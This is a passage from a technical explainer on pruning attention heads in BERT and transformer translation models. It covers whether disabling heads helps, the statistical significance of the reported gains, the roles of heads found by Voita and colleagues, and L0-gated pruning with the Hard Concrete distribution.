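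The damage also depended a lot on the kind of test. On six tasks where the model picks from a few given options, the average score fell from 65.55% to 63.96%, a small loss like those reported in 2019. On school mathematics problems, where the same pruned model has to write out a solution of up to 256 tokens, the score fell from 49.66% to 36.16%. Liu and Liu attribute the gap to the difficulty of the tasks, since picking one of a few options is generally easier than predicting each next token from the whole vocabulary. Scores also fell more on mathematics than on short factual questions, which they attribute to errors that accumulate over a long answer. The GLUE tasks on which Michel and colleagues tested BERT all involve choosing between two or three options.

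## Does BERT get better when some heads or layers are switched off?

When Michel and colleagues removed heads from a translation model one at a time, most removals raised BLEU slightly. Kovaleva and colleagues found something similar in BERT and drew a bolder conclusion, that certain heads harm the model and disabling them improves it. The evidence for the improvement is weak, but the same experiment supports a more modest claim that, on these tasks, BERT hardly needs the attention pattern that any one layer has learned.

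### The experiment

Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base separately on seven GLUE tasks: MNLI, QNLI, SST-2, MRPC, RTE, QQP (judging whether two Quora questions mean the same) and STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are). Without further training, they then used the uniform-attention method to disable first one head at a time and then all 12 heads in a layer together.

On every task, disabling some heads lowered the score and disabling others raised it. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B to 1.2 on MRPC. On MRPC and RTE, disabling a head raised the score on average. The largest gain overall came from disabling all the attention heads in the first layer on RTE, which added 3.2 points to a baseline of 64.6%. On QNLI and MNLI, disabling a layer lowered the score by up to 0.2 points.

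### Five attention patterns

Kovaleva and colleagues had a reason to expect spare heads, because many heads in BERT seemed to be doing the same thing. They drew each head's attention weights as a square grid, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it attends to, and sorted the grids into five types:

- Vertical: nearly all tokens attend to the same one or two tokens, usually the special markers that BERT's input format puts at the start of the text and after each sentence.
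- Diagonal: each token attends to the one before or after it.
- Vertical and diagonal: a mixture of these two.
- Block: when the input is a pair of sentences, each token spreads its attention over its own sentence.
- Heterogeneous: the weights depend on the input and have no fixed shape.

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 grids by hand, trained a small image classifier on them (F1 score 0.86), and ran it on up to 1,000 validation examples per task. The share classified as heterogeneous ranged from 32% on MRPC to 61% on QQP. They treated this as an upper limit on the share of heads that could be tracking linguistic structure beyond neighbouring words and markers.

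The repetition suggests redundancy but doesn't establish it. Two heads with identical attention weights can have different value matrices, and so take different information from the same tokens. An irregular, or heterogeneous, pattern also doesn't mean that a head is useful. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, pruned BERT using Michel and colleagues' gradient score. They found a correlation of 0.015 between a head having a heterogeneous pattern and surviving in all five fine-tuning runs. The correlation was still only 0.025 when they multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, which gives a better idea of how much a token contributes.

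Kovaleva and colleagues also searched for heads with a specific linguistic function. They used short sentences from FrameNet, a database in which annotators label the semantic roles of phrases, such as who feels an emotion. Two of BERT's 144 heads tended to link the same words as the annotators. In "He was becoming agitated", both gave "he" a high weight when updating "agitated". Yet disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks, and Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned BERT does not rely on this information. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the two heads have similar patterns and each may compensate for the other when only one is disabled.

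Another pair of heads did matter on both STS-B and RTE. They gave high weights to words that occurred in both input sentences, which is a sensible shortcut for judging whether two sentences are similar or whether one follows from the other. So only some of the heads with a recognisable function were important to the fine-tuned models.

### Is the improvement real?

RTE has a very small validation set. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues, 2020) lists the sizes, so readers can convert the reported changes into numbers of examples.

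| Task | Validation examples | Reported change | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 277 | +3.2 points (one layer) | +9 |
| MRPC | 408 | +1.2 points (one head) | +5 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | up to −0.2 points (one layer) | −11 |
| MNLI | 9,815 | up to −0.2 points (one layer) | −20 |

(The MRPC row assumes that the gain is in accuracy and not F1.)

The 3.2-point gain on RTE therefore amounts to nine sentence pairs. At 64.6% accuracy, the standard error of a score on 277 examples is

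$$\sqrt{\frac{0.646 \times 0.354}{277}} \approx 0.029,$$

or 2.9 points, so the gain is barely larger than the uncertainty in the baseline itself. As with the MNLI results of Michel and colleagues, a paired test is fairer. With a net gain of nine, McNemar's statistic is $81/(b+c)$, which passes the 0.05 threshold of 3.84 only if the two versions differ on 21 pairs or fewer. Kovaleva and colleagues don't give that number.

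Even with 21 changed answers, the gain would not be convincing, because the first layer was the best of twelve. Suppose that disabling a layer's attention changes whether 21 answers are right, and that each change is equally likely to help or hurt. For a layer chosen in advance, the chance of a net gain of nine or more is about 4%. If the twelve layers' results are independent, the chance that at least one gains that much is about 38%.

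With 144 heads to choose from, a gain by chance is even more likely. If disabling each head changes only five answers on MRPC, again at random, all five will be improvements one time in 32. Four or five of the 144 heads should therefore show a gain of five pairs even if no head is harmful. The finding that heads were harmful on average on MRPC and RTE is no stronger, because a single baseline score that was low by chance could produce it, as with the translation heads.

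RTE scores vary between random seeds by about as much as the gain from disabling the first layer. When Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned the full BERT-base with five seeds, its RTE accuracy averaged 63% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Sajjad and colleagues got 67.87% from an intact BERT-base, or 188 correct answers out of 277. Disabling the first layer added nine correct answers to the 64.6% baseline, which also makes 188, so the improved model did no better than another team's intact one. Sajjad and colleagues also saw RTE accuracy fall by 5.05 points when they deleted two layers and return to 67.87% when they deleted four. The drop was not significant by McNemar's test at the 0.05 level.

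Card and colleagues warn that when a gain on a small test set is statistically significant, its size is probably exaggerated. They suggest it may be time to stop using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models.

Another problem is that Kovaleva and colleagues had low baselines. Their fine-tuned models scored 78.6% on MNLI and 84.4% on QNLI. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) got 83.7% and 91.7% from the same pre-trained model. They had searched for good training settings, but that can't be the main reason for the gap, because Sajjad and colleagues got 84.0% and 91.1% with default settings. It is not clear why the earlier scores were so low. The gaps of 5 and 7 points are far larger than any of the gains from disabling heads, and a head that lowers accuracy in a poorly fine-tuned model may be harmless in a good one. Budhraja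 and colleagues left RTE, MRPC and STS-B out of their experiments because results on them tend to be noisy.

### Disabling attention and deleting layers

The small losses are more reliable than the gains because they were measured on the large validation sets. Replacing one layer's learned attention with averaging lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points on MNLI and QNLI. The low baselines weaken this result too, since a model that makes poor use of its attention loses less when that attention is replaced. But Michel and colleagues started from a BERT that scored about 84% on MNLI, and keeping only one head in any single layer never lowered its score by more than a point. Budhraja and colleagues removed every head from the first layer and fine-tuned what was left, and accuracy on MNLI fell by only 0.04 points.

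Disabling a layer's attention does not make the layer itself dispensable, because uniform attention still passes information between tokens and the feed-forward network, which holds about two thirds of a BERT layer's weights, still runs. Sajjad and colleagues deleted entire layers from the pre-trained model and then fine-tuned it on each task. Without the top two layers, BERT lost 0.78 points on MNLI and 1.28 on QNLI, and without the top six it lost 2.91 and 3.49. Deleting layers from the bottom did the most damage of all the strategies they tried, even after fine-tuning. Those layers included the first, whose attention Kovaleva and colleagues could disable with an apparent gain.

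### Harmful heads in other models

Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, reported a similar improvement in a transformer that summarizes news articles. They measured quality with ROUGE, which counts the words (ROUGE-1) or pairs of adjacent words (ROUGE-2) that a summary shares with a human-written one. When they zeroed heads one at a time, only one changed ROUGE-1 significantly, and training had tied that head to copying words from the article. Zeroing even a head that concentrated on place names caused no significant loss.

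Baan and colleagues saw the improvement only when they trained the model with gates, as Voita and colleagues had done. With two encoder heads closed, ROUGE-1 rose from 38.76 to 39.12. They think the penalty on open gates helped the model generalise. But the gain of 0.36 points is small. A second copy of the original model, trained from a different random seed, scored lower than the first on ROUGE-2 by the same amount.

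Some newer work also has a selection problem. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) zeroed single heads in language models and tested the models on 500 mathematics problems. In their most striking example, removing one head raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16 points. That category has 38 problems, so the gain is six problems, and they found the head by comparing many heads on those same problems.

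Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, avoided this by choosing which heads to remove on one set of examples and measuring the effect on another. They tested three language models of about 3 billion parameters on four tasks: arithmetic, programming, yes-or-no reading questions, and picking the likeliest continuation of a text. For each model and task, they zeroed each head in turn, selected the ten whose removal helped most, and tried removing every combination of up to three of those. They then tested the best combination on the held-out examples, with no further training.

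Accuracy rose in all twelve cases, by at least 1.3 points. The largest gain took the model SmolLM3 from 70.4% to 83.5% on arithmetic. Some of the smaller gains could be noise. For example, SmolLM3's 1.6-point gain on the programming task is eight problems out of 500. But luck in choosing the heads cannot explain a 13-point gain on 1,000 fresh arithmetic problems, so some trained models contain heads that make them worse at a particular task.

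Nguyen, Bair and Kolter also offer a theory of how successful training could produce such a head. Take three inputs $U$, $V$ and $W$, each equal to 1 or −1 at random. In task A the right answer is $bV$, so the model should ignore $U$. In task B it is $aU + cW$. A model trained equally on both must settle on one coefficient $u$ for the shared input $U$, and its average squared error from that input is

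$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,u^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a-u)^2,$$

which is smallest at $u = a/2$. Each task then has an error of $a^2/4$. In their simplified attention model, they prove that training from small random weights concentrates the disputed input in particular heads. Zeroing those heads sets $u$ to 0. The error on task A disappears, but the error on task B rises to $a^2$, and the average over the two tasks doubles. On this account a head can be harmful for one task and still belong in the best model for both.

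This explanation fits a general-purpose language model better than it fits the BERT models of 2019. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned a separate BERT for each task, so the heads were trained for only one task during fine-tuning. Pre-training might have left some unhelpful heads, and fine-tuning would have had the least data to correct them on RTE and MRPC, which have only a few thousand training examples each. These two tasks also have the smallest validation sets, so we would expect the largest gains there whether the heads were harmful or the gains were noise. Distinguishing these explanations would require choosing the heads or layers using one set of examples and measuring the gain on another, preferably over several fine-tuning runs.

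## What do the most important heads in a translation model do?

Removing a head shows whether a model needs it but not what it does, so before pruning any, Voita and colleagues studied the most important heads in a translation model's encoder. They ranked the encoder's self-attention heads by how much each contributed to the model's predictions, then examined the attention weights of the highest-ranked ones. They described three roles: attending to a neighbouring token, to a grammatically related word, and to rare words.

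They trained four transformer-base models, each with 48 encoder heads. Three translate from English, one each into Russian, German and French. They trained each of these on 2.5 million sentence pairs released for WMT, an annual translation competition, so that the amount of data would not cause differences between the languages. They trained the fourth, which also translates from English into Russian, on 6 million pairs of film and television subtitles. The subtitle sentences average 8 tokens, compared with 24 in the WMT data.

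### Relevance propagation

Voita and colleagues ranked the heads with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from one prediction and divides the credit for it among the numbers that produced it. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers, to find how much each pixel contributed. Ding, Liu and colleagues applied it to translation in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (2017), and Voita and colleagues followed their rules for dividing the credit.

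The prediction is a logit, the raw score a model gives a word before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. For each token of the translation, the method takes the logit of the top-scoring word as the total relevance and passes it back one layer at a time. If a neuron $v$ is a weighted sum of earlier neurons, then each earlier neuron $u$ receives the share

$$w_{u\to v} = \frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\,u'}$$

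of $v$'s relevance, where $W_{u,v}$ is the weight between the two. A neuron that feeds several later ones adds up what it receives from each. The shares for any $v$ sum to 1, so the total relevance $f$ stays the same from layer to layer:

$$f = \sum_d R_d^{(l+1)} = \sum_d R_d^{(l)}$$

This is the conservation rule. As a small example, suppose heads A and B and the residual connection feed two neurons, $p$ and $q$, and the logit is $2p + q$.

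| | Adds to $p$ | Adds to $q$ | Relevance via $p$ | Relevance via $q$ | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Head B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Residual | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The logit is 14, of which $p$ accounts for 8 and $q$ for 6. Head A supplied half of each, so it receives 4 and 3. The last column again sums to 14.

To score a head, Voita and colleagues added up the relevance of its neurons, divided by the total for all heads in the same layer, and averaged the result over every generated token in a development set. In the example, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.3. Dividing by the heads' total removes the residual connection's share, so the scores in every layer sum to 1 however much that layer's attention contributes. The ranking therefore compares heads only within a layer, and the top head in a layer may still matter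 little to the model.

Because the example is linear, masking A would lower the logit by exactly 7, the same as A's relevance. This equality doesn't hold in a real transformer. Relevance also measures how much a head contributed, not whether the model would work as well without it. Two duplicate heads would both be assigned relevance, even if removing either one changed no answers.

The method can also produce scores that don't make sense as proportions when a head's contribution is negative. If head B added −4 to $q$ instead of 1, the heads' relevances would be 7 and −2, and their scores 1.4 and −0.4. A later paper, *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020), counted only positive contributions because including negative ones had given patterns that did not look reasonable.

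Products are harder still because there is no natural way to split the credit between the factors. When attention multiplies a weight by a value, neither produces anything without the other. The 2019 rule splits the credit by size, so in 0.5 × 1.5 the first factor gets a quarter and the second three quarters. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) shows that another propagation rule gives each factor the full amount, which breaks conservation, and proposes a rescaling to restore it. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) finds that conservation can also fail inside attention heads for a related method, Gradient × Input, so some heads get too much credit and others too little. Voita, Sennrich and Titov point out that the original rules do not directly fit attention layers. They worked out an extension for steps such as the softmax and layer normalisation, noting that the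 2019 paper had not described one.

For these reasons, small differences in relevance mean little. But the differences Voita and colleagues plotted were large, with a few heads in each layer scoring far above the rest.

### Confidence

A much simpler measure gave a similar ranking. The confidence of a head is its largest attention weight, averaged over tokens:

$$\mathrm{conf} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \alpha_{ij}$$

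If a head's largest weight is 0.8 when it updates one token and 0.4 when it updates another, its confidence over those two tokens is 0.6. Voita and colleagues left out weights on the end-of-sentence marker because it is not a real token. They found that confidence agreed with relevance "to a reasonable extent", but the most relevant head in the first layer was the one clear exception, with low confidence.

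Confidence is attractive for pruning because computing it requires no backward pass and no decisions about how to split credit. *Losing Heads in the Lottery* (Behnke and Heafield, 2020) used it as the only criterion for choosing which heads to remove early in training. But the models kept training afterwards and could adapt, so the good results don't show that the low-confidence heads had contributed nothing.

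Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?* by masking heads without retraining. Their model translates five languages into English and has 96 encoder heads. Removing the least confident encoder heads first did less damage than removing heads at random, and confidence was the best of the three measures they tried, all of which take little compute. They could remove about 30% of the heads with little loss of BLEU. For cross-attention, a measure of how evenly a head covers the source sentence worked better, which makes sense because a translation has to account for every part of the source.

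A greedy search did better than any of the measures that need less computation. At each step it masked each remaining head in turn, then removed the one whose loss lowered BLEU least. Doing this for all 96 heads means translating the development set 4,656 times. So confidence is a useful shortcut, but it doesn't capture everything that determines a head's importance.

A head's confidence doesn't account for the length of the vectors it weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out that a token's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight multiplied by a transformed vector ($x_jW^VW^O$ in the notation used here). If that vector is very short, even a weight of 0.9 contributes almost nothing. In BERT, the separator marker gets large weights but has short vectors, and the heads that give it the most weight tend to be those in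 which its vector is shortest (a rank correlation of −0.69). A head that attends to the separator nearly all the time would therefore have high confidence but do very little. Voita and colleagues excluded the end-of-sentence marker, which probably removes some of these cases in translation models. In BERT, though, commas and full stops show a weaker version of the same pattern.

### Positional heads

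Voita and colleagues call a head positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was always the previous or next token. The largest weight averaged above 0.8 for every positional head in their models, and these heads were largely the ones with the highest confidence and relevance.

This is the best established of the three roles. The test is strict, needs no outside annotation, and leaves little room for interpretation, since a head that passes it does nearly the same thing in every sentence. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, also found such heads in an English-to-German model they trained themselves. Three heads attended to the previous token, with a median weight of 93.5%, and one attended to the next token, with about 95%. They define confidence as the average weight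 on that neighbour, not the largest weight wherever it falls. The pattern is so regular that other researchers later replaced learned heads with fixed rules.

### Syntactic heads

The second role concerns dependency relations, the grammatical links between pairs of words. In "The old dog quickly chased cats", "dog" is the subject of "chased", "cats" is its direct object, "old" modifies "dog", and "quickly" modifies "chased". Voita and colleagues tested for these four relations because they are common and some of them affect word endings in the target languages. A Russian verb, for example, has to agree with its subject.

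They ran CoreNLP, an automatic parser, on held-out English sentences (50,000 of them for the WMT models) to label the relations. For each head, they then counted how often a word's largest attention weight fell on the other word in the relation. They counted each direction separately, so they measured how often a head attends most to "cats" when it updates "chased", and also how often it attends most to "chased" when it updates "cats".

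Many syntactically related words are next to each other, so a positional head would often pick out the right word by accident. Voita and colleagues therefore compared each head with a baseline that always guesses the most common relative position for the relation. They call a head syntactic if its accuracy is at least 10% higher than the baseline's. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best head for each relation in the two English-to-Russian models, followed by that of the baseline.

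| Attention from → to | WMT: best head / baseline | Subtitles: best head / baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Verb → subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| Subject → verb | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
| Verb → object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| Object → verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| Noun → adjective | 74 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Adjective → noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Verb → adverb | 48 / 46 | 38 / 33 |
| Adverb → verb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

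The evidence is strong for objects. One head finds the object of 78% of verbs, while guessing the same relative position every time finds at most 41%, so the head must respond to something other than distance. Accuracy for subjects is also well above this baseline, particularly in the subtitles. For adjectives, three of the four results are within 2 points of the baseline, so a head that always attends to the adjacent token would do almost as well. The adverb results are only slightly better.

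The paper doesn't specify what "10% higher" means. If it means 10 percentage points, 9 of the 16 results count as syntactic, two of them by exactly 10 points. If it means 10% of the baseline, 12 count, including three of the four adverb results.

The baseline rules out only the possibility that a head simply attends to a fixed position. A head that attended to the nearest noun after the verb would find many direct objects and beat the baseline, and the accuracies can't distinguish this shortcut from fuller parsing. They are also measured only on words that have the relation in question. A head could find the object of most verbs and still do something quite different for the other words in the sentence.

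Errors by the parser, CoreNLP, are a smaller concern. It may make more of them on the fragmentary language of subtitles, but random errors would lower a good head's score, so they are unlikely to have produced a gap of 37 points. Errors could bias the result if the parser and the head make the same ones, for instance because both favour nearby words.

It is unclear why the verb-to-subject score is so much higher for subtitles. Voita and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the variety of grammatical persons is responsible. About 91% of subjects in the WMT data are in the third person, whereas 32% of those in the subtitles are in the first person and 21% in the second, so a Russian translation has to choose among more verb endings. Shorter sentences could also help because they contain fewer wrong words to attend to, but that should also have raised verb-to-object accuracy, which fell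 from 78% to 61%.

Several heads often tracked the same relation, so a model might depend on finding a verb's subject but not on any particular head that finds it.

### The rare-word head

The most relevant head in the first layer, which had low confidence, attended to uncommon words. All four models had such a head, and it was far more relevant than the other heads in its layer. For the subtitle model, Voita and colleagues looked at sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most frequent. The head pointed to the rarest token in 66% of these sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%. In the WMT models, it pointed to one of the two rarest in more than half of such sentences.

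These rates are far above chance. A head that pointed at random would pick the rarest token 1/8 of the time in an 8-token sentence, and one of the two rarest 1/12 of the time in a 24-token sentence. But Voita and colleagues did not set a threshold for this role or compare it with a baseline. Rare tokens are often names or nouns, so a head that preferred names or nouns would also score well on this measure.

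The head's purpose is also unknown. *MT Weekly Analyzing Self Attention* (2019), a blog post on the paper, guesses that rare words reveal a lot about a sentence's topic. That would be useful in the first layer, before other heads have gathered much context. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that rarer words have much longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the attention weight a word receives is almost uncorrelated with its frequency (0.06). BERT thus favours rare words through the size of their vectors. But these figures are averages over all heads, so BERT could still have a single head that works like the one in the translation models.

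### From attention to function

Voita and colleagues found the three roles by looking at attention weights, "paying particular attention" to heads with high relevance, so the list of roles came from heads already ranked as important. A head without a label may have a role that nobody looked for. Correia and colleagues found one such role in their English-to-German model. When the current token was a question word, a head placed on average 98.5% of its weight on the question mark. So it is risky to call most heads "useless" partly because they have no linguistically interpretable role, as Behnke and Heafield do in summarising the 2019 paper.

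High relevance indicates that a head's output contributes to the prediction, and high accuracy on a grammatical relation indicates which words the head attends to. Neither establishes that the grammatical link is the part of the output that matters to the prediction. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) observes that researchers often explain a model's decisions by its attention weights, although the reliability of this "is not proven".

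More recent studies of translation in large language models select heads by intervening on them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, gave Llama-2-7B prompts asking it to translate a single word. They then replaced each head's activity with its activity on a prompt where the word "Nothing" replaced the target language. This changed the correct answer's logit by more than 1% for fewer than 5% of heads. Knocking out the top heads sharply reduced accuracy, while knocking out random ones changed it by no more than about 2%.

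That is better evidence of importance than relevance propagation gives, but Zhang and colleagues still followed Voita and colleagues in naming the roles by where the heads attend. The names have also changed meaning. Zhang and colleagues describe their "positional" heads as attending mainly to adjacent tokens, yet report that these heads spread their attention evenly over the input. A head that did so would fail the 90% test that Voita and colleagues used in 2019.

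Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, defined heads' roles by their effects instead. They gave language models five example translations followed by a new sentence, but corrupted the examples by either mixing the languages of the translations or using translations in the right language that were unrelated to the source sentences. Then they restored one head at a time to its average activity on intact examples and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct next token. A head that helps when the languages are mixed carries information about which language to write in, and a head that helps when the translations are unrelated carries information about the task of preserving meaning.

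Under 1% of heads stood out in either test, with little overlap between the two groups. When Lasnier and colleagues zeroed the language heads, the models could no longer translate into the right language, which links those heads to that function regardless of which tokens they attend to. A similar test of a subject-tracking head in an English-to-Russian model would remove the head and count the errors in verb endings, but Voita and colleagues measured only BLEU when they removed heads.

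## How does gated pruning work, and which heads survive it?

Voita and colleagues had found roles for the most relevant heads in their encoders, but they did not know whether the rest were useless or did necessary work that was harder to name. They therefore trained the models to translate with as few heads as possible and looked at which ones remained. They put a gate on each head and penalised every gate that stayed open. However, the usual way of training a network cannot minimise a count, such as the number of open gates.

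### Why gradient descent cannot minimise a count

The gate $g_k$ multiplies everything that head $k$ produces, and it has the same value for every sentence. The obvious penalty is the number of gates that are not zero, called the L0 norm:

$$L_0(g_1,\dots,g_h) = \sum_{k=1}^{h} \big(1 - [g_k = 0]\big)$$

The square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

Gradient descent measures how the loss changes when each number in the model changes slightly, then adjusts every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work for the count of nonzero gates, because the count stays the same when a gate falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and changes only when the gate reaches exactly zero. Trying every on-off combination instead would mean testing $2^{48}$ of them, about 280 trillion, for the encoder alone.

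Unlike the L0 penalty, a penalty on the sum of the gate values (an L1 penalty) has a slope, but it shrinks useful gates along with useless ones. Training a transformer could also easily avoid most of the L1 penalty by making a gate ten times smaller and the head's block of $W^O$ ten times larger, which would leave the head's output unchanged. This rescaling would not reduce the L0 penalty, which is the same for a gate of 0.1 as for a gate of 1.

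### The Hard Concrete distribution

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, got around the problem by making the gates random. Training adjusts the distribution from which each gate's value is drawn, and the probability of drawing a nonzero value changes smoothly as that distribution shifts.

Louizos and colleagues drew each gate value from a continuous distribution and clipped it at both ends. They named the resulting distribution Hard Concrete. A coin flip for each gate would be simpler, and its penalty would be easy to minimise, but the model's own loss would again depend on a jump from 0 to 1. Drawing a gate value from the Hard Concrete distribution takes three steps.

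1. Sample. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and compute
$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln u - \ln(1-u) + \ln\alpha}{\beta}\right)$$
where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.
2. Stretch. The value $s$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so spread it over a slightly wider range, from $\gamma$ (below 0) to $\zeta$ (above 1):
$$\bar{s} = s\,(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma$$
3. Clip. Turn anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1:
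$$g = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$$

Each gate has one learned parameter, $\ln\alpha$, and raising it makes high gate values more likely. The temperature $\beta$ is fixed and controls how often the draw lands between the two ends. All the randomness comes from $u$, which doesn't depend on $\ln\alpha$, so for any given $u$ the gate is an ordinary function of $\ln\alpha$ and training can compute its slope.

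The stretched value is negative exactly when the gate ends up at 0, so the probability of a non-zero gate has a simple formula:

$$P(g \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\ln\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

To see a gate at work, take the settings that Louizos and colleagues used, $\beta = 2/3$, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$, and let $\ln\alpha$ be 0. Three possible draws are:

| Random number $u$ | Sampled $s$ | Stretched $\bar{s}$ | Gate $g$ |
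|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

The head is off in the first case, at half strength in the second, and fully on in the third. The penalty is $\sigma(0 + 1.599) = 0.83$ regardless of the draw, and its slope at this point is $0.83 \times 0.17 = 0.14$, so every training step pushes $\ln\alpha$ down a little. If the head is useful, the translation loss pushes $\ln\alpha$ up, but only on draws like the second. In the first and third cases, a small change in $\ln\alpha$ doesn't change the clipped gate, so the translation loss has no slope there.

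As $\ln\alpha$ moves away from 0, the gate becomes more predictable.

| $\ln\alpha$ | Chance of exactly 0 | Chance of a value in between | Chance of exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 92% | 8% | 0.4% |
| −2 | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| 2 | 3% | 37% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 8% | 92% |

Voita and colleagues drew new gate values for each batch of training sentences. By the end of training, nearly every gate was either almost certain to be 0 or almost certain to be 1. The penalty explains the zeros, but it doesn't favour a gate of 1 over a gate of 0.6. They attribute the ones to the noise. While $\ln\alpha$ is near 0, the strength of the head changes at random from batch to batch, so later layers can't rely on it. A head the model needs therefore works better with its gate fully open. At test time they set each gate to 0 or 1, whichever was more probable, and ran the model as an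 ordinary transformer with some heads missing.

The temperature affects how quickly this happens. justheuristic, a programmer who published an implementation of the gate, set the default to 0.33 and noted that lower values make the gate more like an on-off switch but take longer to train. At $\ln\alpha = 0$, this setting reduces the chance of an in-between value from 66% to 38%.

Louizos and colleagues derived the method for single weights, but in their experiments on image classifiers they gave each neuron one gate for all of its weights. Voita and colleagues applied the method to a larger unit, giving each attention head one gate.

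### The full objective

The quantity that training minimises is

$$L(\theta, \phi) = L_{\text{xent}}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda \sum_{k} P(g_k \neq 0 \mid \phi_k)$$

$\theta$ stands for the transformer's ordinary weights and $\phi$ for the parameters of the gates. $L_{\text{xent}}$ is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for translation, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. The sum is the expected number of open gates, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much each one adds to the loss.

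The toy case with two duplicate heads illustrates what $\lambda$ does. The loss was 0.002 with both heads on, 0.127 with one and 2.127 with neither. Adding $\lambda$ for every open head gives these totals:

| Heads on | $\lambda = 0.05$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | **0.102** | 1.002 | 6.002 |
| A only, or B only | 0.177 | **0.627** | 3.127 |
| neither | 2.127 | 2.127 | **2.127** |

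It is best to keep both heads when the penalty $\lambda$ is below about 0.12, one when it is between about 0.12 and 2, and neither when it is higher. The gradient score of Michel and colleagues rates both heads as unimportant and may remove them in the same step. Gates can avoid this because, as one closes, the slope for the other steepens. Gradient descent may still miss the best set of heads in a real model, but the objective does account for the heads' combined effect.

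Voita and colleagues added the gates to a fully trained model and continued training with the penalty. In preliminary experiments, this scored 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU higher than using the penalty from the start or training a model with the same number of heads from scratch. The number of surviving heads depends on $\lambda$ and can't be set directly. In their released code, Voita and colleagues give 0.1 as an example value and warn that other datasets may need different ones. Li and colleagues later reran the method and found it hard to tune $\lambda$ to reach a chosen number of heads.

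### Pruning only the encoder

Voita and colleagues first added gates only to the encoder's 48 self-attention heads. They froze the decoder and trained the encoder's weights together with the gates. The English-to-Russian model trained on WMT data stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model with 10 heads (21%) left. The one trained on subtitles lost 0.25 BLEU with only 4 heads (8%) left. Since the encoder has six layers, at least two of them had no attention heads left in that model.

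Readers would not notice either loss. The subtitle result is more extreme, but those sentences are short, so there is less for attention to do. Removing a similar share of encoder heads without retraining reduced quality much more. The English-to-French model of Michel and colleagues lost about 6 BLEU with around 19 of its 96 encoder heads left. Retraining is an obvious candidate to explain the difference, but it may not account for all of it because the two models also differ in size, language and training data.

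Because the decoder was frozen, the pruned encoder had to keep producing vectors that the decoder could use. But the rest of the encoder could still adapt, and the released code also lets the source-word vectors change in these runs. So a trained encoder can adapt to using only 10 heads, but the other 38 may have been useful before pruning.

### Pruning all 144 heads

Voita and colleagues then put gates on all three kinds of attention. For comparison, they trained a new model from random weights for each pruned model, with the same number of heads in each layer. They report how many heads of each type were kept, and the totals and percentages below are calculated from those counts.

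| Data | Encoder / decoder / cross-attention | Heads kept | Share kept | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 48 / 48 / 48 | 144 | 100% | 29.6 (unpruned) | – |
| WMT | 14 / 31 / 30 | 75 | 52% | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| WMT | 12 / 21 / 25 | 58 | 40% | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| WMT | 8 / 13 / 15 | 36 | 25% | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| WMT | 5 / 9 / 12 | 26 | 18% | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Subtitles | 48 / 48 / 48 | 144 | 100% | 32.4 (unpruned) | – |
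| Subtitles | 27 / 31 / 46 | 104 | 72% | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| Subtitles | 13 / 17 / 31 | 61 | 42% | 32.23 | 31.98 |
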